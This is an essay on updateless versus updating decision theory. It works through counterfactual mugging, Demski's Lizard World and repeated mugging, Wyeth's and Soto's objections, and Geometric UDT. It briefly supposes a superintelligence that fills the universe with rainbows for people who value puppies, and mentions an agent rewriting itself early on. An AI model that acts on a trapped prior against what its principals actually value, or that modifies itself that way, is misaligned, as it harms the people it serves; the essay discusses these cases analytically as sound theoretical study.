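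EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) × [Σ_H P(H | o) × u(H, π(o))]

The expression in square brackets is an act's expected utility under the posterior, which an updating agent maximises. The act chosen for each observation appears in only one bracket, so the choices are independent. P(o) weights the bracket but does not change which act maximises it. For every observation with positive probability, the best policy therefore prescribes the act that an updating agent would choose after seeing it.

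The coin is fair with probability 90% and otherwise lands heads 30% of the time. After one toss, the agent may pay 0.12 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin is biased.

| Policy | Expected gain under the prior |
|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 |
| Buy whatever the toss | −0.0200 |
| Buy after tails only | 0.0076 |
| Buy after heads only | −0.0276 |

An updating agent gets the same result without comparing policies. After tails its probability for the biased coin is 0.135, so it buys. After heads the probability is 0.0625, so it doesn't.

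Statisticians call this agreement dynamic consistency, because the plan that looked best before the data arrived still looks best afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that a Bayesian with a given prior is dynamically consistent in any ordinary statistical decision problem. The paper contrasts this with decision-makers who minimise their worst-case loss. A "least favourable" prior can represent their choices too, but it changes with the problem and the available decision rules, so it does not describe anyone's beliefs.

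The argument also covers agents that act many times and whose acts affect what they see, if the payoff in each branch depends only on acts taken in that branch and the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. The sum can then be maximized one decision at a time, starting with the last and working backward, with each choice made assuming the best later choices. For a farmer who gives the new wheat a 5% chance, never planting it is also the best policy under her prior, so she never plants it whether she updates or not.

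In such problems, washout fails for the updateless agent whenever it fails for the updating agent. With an exponential prior on the concentration of a Dirichlet process, both agents permanently give the guess a share of the weight. Both interpret the library questionnaires using the same unrevisable belief about people who never reply, and a dogmatic prior keeps both in the lagoon. When the prior does wash out, their bets improve equally fast.

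### Counterfactual mugging

The standard problem in which the agents disagree is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

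The payoff on heads now depends on π(tails), an act the agent doesn't take in that branch, so the sum no longer splits by observation. If p is the prior probability of heads and money has constant value, a policy of paying is worth

p × 10,000 − (1 − p) × 100

With a fair coin this is $4,950, and it is positive whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 0.99%. An updateless agent with a 1% prior for heads would therefore pay even after seeing tails, because paying has an expected gain of $1 under that prior. An updating agent refuses because it is certain that it would lose $100 and gain nothing. The table shows the weights behind the two decisions for a fair coin.

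| Branch | Prior | Likelihood of seeing tails | Updating agent's weight | Updateless agent's weight | Effect of being disposed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +$10,000 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −$100 |
| Weighted total | | | −$100 | +$4,950 | |

The updating agent multiplies each branch's prior by its likelihood and rescales. The updateless agent leaves that multiplication out.

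Omega doesn't need to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability q, being disposed to pay raises the expected payout on heads by (2q − 1) × $10,000. With a fair coin, paying is therefore the better policy whenever q is above 50.5%.

The case for paying is that, before the toss, the updating agent itself would gladly have signed a contract to pay on tails. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* therefore describes such recommendations as a form of cooperation with one's past self. The cost of updating is clearer in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An updating agent refuses either way and gets nothing, while an agent that pays either way always gains $9,900.

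*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of one half in the calculation come from, given that Omega has already tossed the coin when the agent hears of it. They have to come from a prior that the agent held, or would have held, before the toss. An updating agent could be careless about that prior, since seeing the coin replaces it, but the prior determines what an updateless agent decides.

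### Evidence that the branches share

An updateless agent ignores less evidence than its name suggests, even in a counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega tosses the same coin every week. The agent's prior gives equal probability to the coin being fair and to it landing heads only 0.1% of the time. When the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent if it would have handed over $100 had that week's toss landed tails after the same earlier tosses.

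In the first week the prior probability of heads is about 25%, so the updateless agent pays. After six tails in a row, its policy is to refuse. The contribution of that history to the prior expected utility is

Σ_H P(H) × P(six tails | H) × [P(heads | H) × 10,000 − P(tails | H) × 100]

Both of this week's branches contain the six earlier tails, so the likelihood of those tails multiplies the weight of each branch. This has the same effect as updating on the first six tosses, which lowers the agent's probability of heads to about 0.9%, just under 1/101. Only the seventh toss, which separates the two branches, has no effect on the weights. An updateless agent can thus learn the bias of a coin, the honesty of Omega or the laws of physics in the usual way, as long as the branches that affect each other contain the same evidence about them.

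### Demski's repeated mugging and Lizard World

The difficulty becomes serious when the same separating fact matters repeatedly. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes a case in which Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega returns every week forever to ask for another $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which a simulated copy of the agent handed over its $100 after tails.

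Under the prior, always paying beats always refusing by the same reasoning as before, so the updateless agent never stops paying. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a million dollars in a branch it knows isn't real. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and offers a harder version for those who don't. In that version a digit of π replaces the coin, so the agent pays every week for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. Some readers of the post were content to keep paying.

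Demski's other example is a stronger argument. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. An updateless agent on Earth then refuses counterfactual muggings if the lizards' reward is worth more than the muggings. For a single mugging decided by a fair coin, the reward has to exceed $4,950. If the prior probability of Lizard World is only one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion, but a very broad prior sets no limit on the reward.

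In that example the lizards only make the updateless agent behave like the updating agent, but a small change makes the updateless agent do worse. Suppose the lizards have a prior probability of 2% and give a reward worth 1,000 to anyone whose policy is never to carry an umbrella on Earth, and that a lifetime of getting wet has a value of −10. The umbrella-free policy has an expected gain of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and an expected loss of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the updateless agent gets wet for life. An updating agent sees that it is on Earth and buys an umbrella.

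One reader objected that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too. A Bayesian who gives a high prior to a hidden god that rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple, and may never see anything that changes this. This is the fisherman's situation again. Demski replied that the updateless agent has both this problem and the Lizard World problem. An updating agent's prior also contains likelihoods, so evidence can count against the god, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses may give the god little weight. An updateless agent on Earth has the best possible evidence against Lizard World, but still gives the lizards the same weight as before. Favouring simplicity may not help either, because lizards that reward the same conduct in many worlds can be described without singling out Earth.

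Other lizards might reward people for carrying umbrellas. Demski granted that he had overstated how certain a broad prior was to mislead an updateless agent, but he doubted that all such influences would cancel out.

### Wyeth's objection and the size of the gap

Wyeth questions consistency as a standard of rationality. Betting arguments and axioms of coherent belief give good reasons for an agent's probabilities to fit together, but they place few limits on where the probabilities start. Washing out was supposed to make up for this, and Wyeth objects that updateless decision theory gives it up for the sake of consistency.

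In the strongest version, as Wyeth describes it, an updateless agent should keep even the commitments it would have made before it existed, in case other agents examined its code before anyone switched it on. It would then choose as if it knew nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. Defenders might answer that such an agent would do best across all mathematically possible universes. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe these universes exist, and expects agents that care only about the actual universe to outcompete the others locally.

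The decomposition suggests that the two kinds of agent differ less than this contrast implies. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) expresses a similar hope, that an updateless agent will act like an updating one wherever that is optimal. Neither he nor Wyeth states this as a claim about washout, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference. When branches don't interact, an updateless agent is as well protected as an updating one. Washout corrects both agents when it works, and a better experiment helps both when it fails. The council's advisers would read interviews with silent residents the same way whether or not they updated, because following the interviews is already the best policy under the prior.

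A simple inequality shows what remains of the gap. Measure total utility from 0 to 1, and suppose an agent gives the true world a weight w and picks the best policy by its weights. Its policy can fall short of the best one for the true world by at most

(1 − w) / w

Switching to the best policy for the true world would gain w times the shortfall there and lose at most 1 − w across all other worlds, so the agent would have switched if the shortfall were larger than the inequality allows. The inequality limits the shortfall to about 0.01 when w is 0.99, but sets no useful limit when w is one in a million. For an updating agent looking ahead, w is the true world's posterior weight, which evidence raises towards 1 when washout succeeds. An updateless agent is protected in the same way when branches don't interact. When they do, w can stay at its prior value for ever, and that value is tiny in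 a prior broad enough to include every computable world. Further evidence gathered on Earth cannot reduce the weight this agent gives to the lizards.

Wyeth is right about priors that contain strong links between branches, which may include most broad priors. He is less convincing when he treats the updating agent as generally safe, because many of its failures are unrelated to updatelessness.

Wyeth instead proposes an agent that starts with evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, and uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. Such an agent would prepare for a mugging it could foresee, but would not honour commitments it never had reason to make. Wyeth admits that if the agent can rewrite itself from its creation, it may commit itself while it still knows little, and so have much of the same trouble. He attributes this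 partly to the situation, since it is unsafe to hand a new agent "a screwdriver to modify itself with" under any decision theory.

### Conditions under which an updateless agent would learn

Demski asks what it would take for an updateless agent to learn. Let P₀ be its prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have after updating on everything it really saw up to time n. He proposes two conditions:

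- **Learning-UDT:** for each n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t the agent acts as an updateless agent with prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

Learning-UDT constrains the prior as much as the agent. It requires the agent's decisions to eventually be best under P₀, P₁, P₂ and all the rest, which is possible only if the same acts eventually become best under all of them. This never happens in the endless mugging on one coin, where paying for ever is best under P₀ but refusing for ever is best under P₁, which includes the fact that the coin landed tails.

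Eventual Learning resolves the conflict by letting the agent update on old evidence. Suppose f(t) lags 52 weeks behind t, so the agent acts on what it knew a year ago. If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent always pays, because the latest toss is never a year old. If Omega keeps returning to one toss, the agent pays 52 times, a total of $5,200, and then stops. The condition doesn't specify how fast the agent must learn, so an ordinary updating agent, with f(t) = t, also satisfies it, though Demski has slower learning in mind. He does not endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad.

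In an imagined dialogue, Demski raises the obvious objection that an agent that eventually updates has a reason to stop itself from doing so. Judged by P₀, the agent forgoes a good bet every week after the 52nd, so it would pay beforehand to make itself permanently updateless. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an agent following UDT would choose to keep following it either. He thinks an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself through ignorance. More fundamentally, the imagined critic assumes that a reason under the prior is a good reason. That holds in a thought experiment, where the author stipulates that the coin is fair, but a real agent has to get its prior from somewhere, with no such guarantee that it is right.

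Proofs that one decision theory is better than others can depend on the same assumption. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that a theory called PDT is optimal among all decision theories if the models agents use to choose their acts are correct and the choice of theory affects utility only through the act. The lizards would violate the second condition if they rewarded agents for how they decide instead of what they do.

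The other route to learning is to keep UDT and limit how strongly branches can affect each other. Demski compares this assumption of bounded entanglement with the assumption that there are no traps. Fear of traps can stop an agent from exploring, and a branch that can affect another forever stops an updateless agent from learning. The comparison is apt because both assumptions give a guarantee by excluding the hypotheses that cause the trouble. An agent that believes the assumption gets the guarantee only if the assumption is true, and Demski concedes for now that nothing rules out Lizard World or the endless mugging. He suspects that a bounded agent might satisfy the assumption anyway, since it can believe in only finitely many such links between branches at a time.

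It is still an open problem whether a rich prior can let ordinary UDT learn and still pay in counterfactual muggings. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), a summary page last edited in May 2026, Demski still writes that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

### Soto on trapped priors

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that muggings are rare but that bargaining between agents often has the same structure. In the game of Chicken, each of two players either stands firm or yields. Suppose a player who stands firm gains 10 if the other yields, a player who yields gains nothing, and both lose 100 if both stand firm. An agent thinks there is a 95% chance that an opponent who foresees its policy will yield. Standing firm then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the updateless agent stands firm even if it sees that its opponent has done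 the same. If both players reason this way, both lose 100. An updating agent yields when it sees that its opponent is standing firm, so it loses nothing, but opponents who know this can stand firm and gain 10 every time.

Soto concludes that every piece of information presents a trade-off. Acting on it helps an agent respond to the facts, but may let other agents exploit it. An updateless agent uses its prior to settle the trade-off in advance, so it can end up with a trapped prior, a mistaken early belief that it keeps acting on regardless of what happens. He compares updatelessness to betting everything on one's prior. Updating agents might survive longer, but he notes that they might also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them.

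Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime defender of such theories, replied that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to avoid information unless another agent punishes it merely for knowing. Soto agreed with this description and said his argument already assumed it. The agent may well use a piece of information because its prior favors doing so, but if the prior wrongly favors ignoring the information, the agent has no later point of view from which to reconsider.

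Another reader argued that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updating one, since it can adopt an updating policy if that looks optimal. This is true when judged by the agent's own prior, but Soto questions that standard. He worries about how the agent does in the actual world when its prior is wrong, and the umbrella example shows that it can then do worse than an updating agent.

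Several people would have an agent update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. A reviewer of Demski's post recommends a version of this, in which the agent relies on its prior about physics and learns about logic. That would answer the part of Wyeth's objection about logical beliefs and would stop payments on a digit of π, but it would not remove the lizards. Soto doubts that the distinction between observation and calculation is sharp, and points out that other agents may not agree to respect it.

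### Changing the prior, or bargaining between hypotheses

Becoming aware of new possibilities may change the cross-branch weights even if data cannot. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) considers agents that have failed to conceive of some relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior to include it and reevaluates its earlier commitments under the revised prior. This could free the agent from a commitment it made in ignorance. But this revision doesn't reduce the weight of a possibility merely because observation has ruled it out, so an agent that knew about the lizards from the beginning would still get wet.

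Demski prefers to fix this by letting the hypotheses bargain. In his 2024 essay, he supposes that Omega asks for payment five times over the same coin flip and that the agent starts with $500. An agent that maximises expected money pays all five times and has nothing left if the coin landed tails. An agent that instead maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, a standard solution to bargaining problems proposed by John Nash, pays twice. It then has $20,500 if the coin landed heads and $300 if it landed tails. The product is 6.15 million, compared with 6.1 million for paying three times.

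*Geometric UDT* makes this a definite proposal, using an example about an artificial superintelligence. Its makers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and give each a probability of one half. The machine can tell which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In a variant, each hypothesis about values is a "nosy neighbour", meaning that it also counts what the machine would have made in the other branch.

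| Policy | Expected value, separate branches | Expected value, nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

When the branches are separate, the updateless machine learns what humans value and provides it, as the decomposition implies. With nosy neighbours, it makes rainbows whatever it learns about humans, because rainbows are slightly more valuable.

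Demski's proposal takes the policy of an updating agent as the default. The machine may depart from it only by maximising the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default, with no hypothesis left worse off than under updating. In the nosy example, more for one hypothesis always means less for the other, so they have nothing to trade and the machine makes what humans value. If heads and tails bargain as separate hypotheses, the machine refuses the ordinary counterfactual mugging, because tails would lose $100 and gain nothing. It accepts the symmetric version, in which both gain $9,900. The rule therefore protects the machine from the lizards, but the machine gives up the one-sided bets that theorists invented UDT to accept.

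A critic replied that making rainbows is correct if, under both hypotheses, it really doesn't matter which branch is real. That seems right if the even odds are the best statement of what humans want. Demski answers that human values are in fact one or the other, that the odds express uncertainty about which, and that a machine that makes rainbows for people who love puppies is an avoidable catastrophe.

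Demski acknowledges a technical weakness in the proposal. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, no policy can benefit both, so the product of gains is never above zero and the rule does not rank a policy that benefits every other hypothesis above the default. Machine learning would commonly produce sets of hypotheses with such pairs. Demski suggests that the policy might then need agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values.
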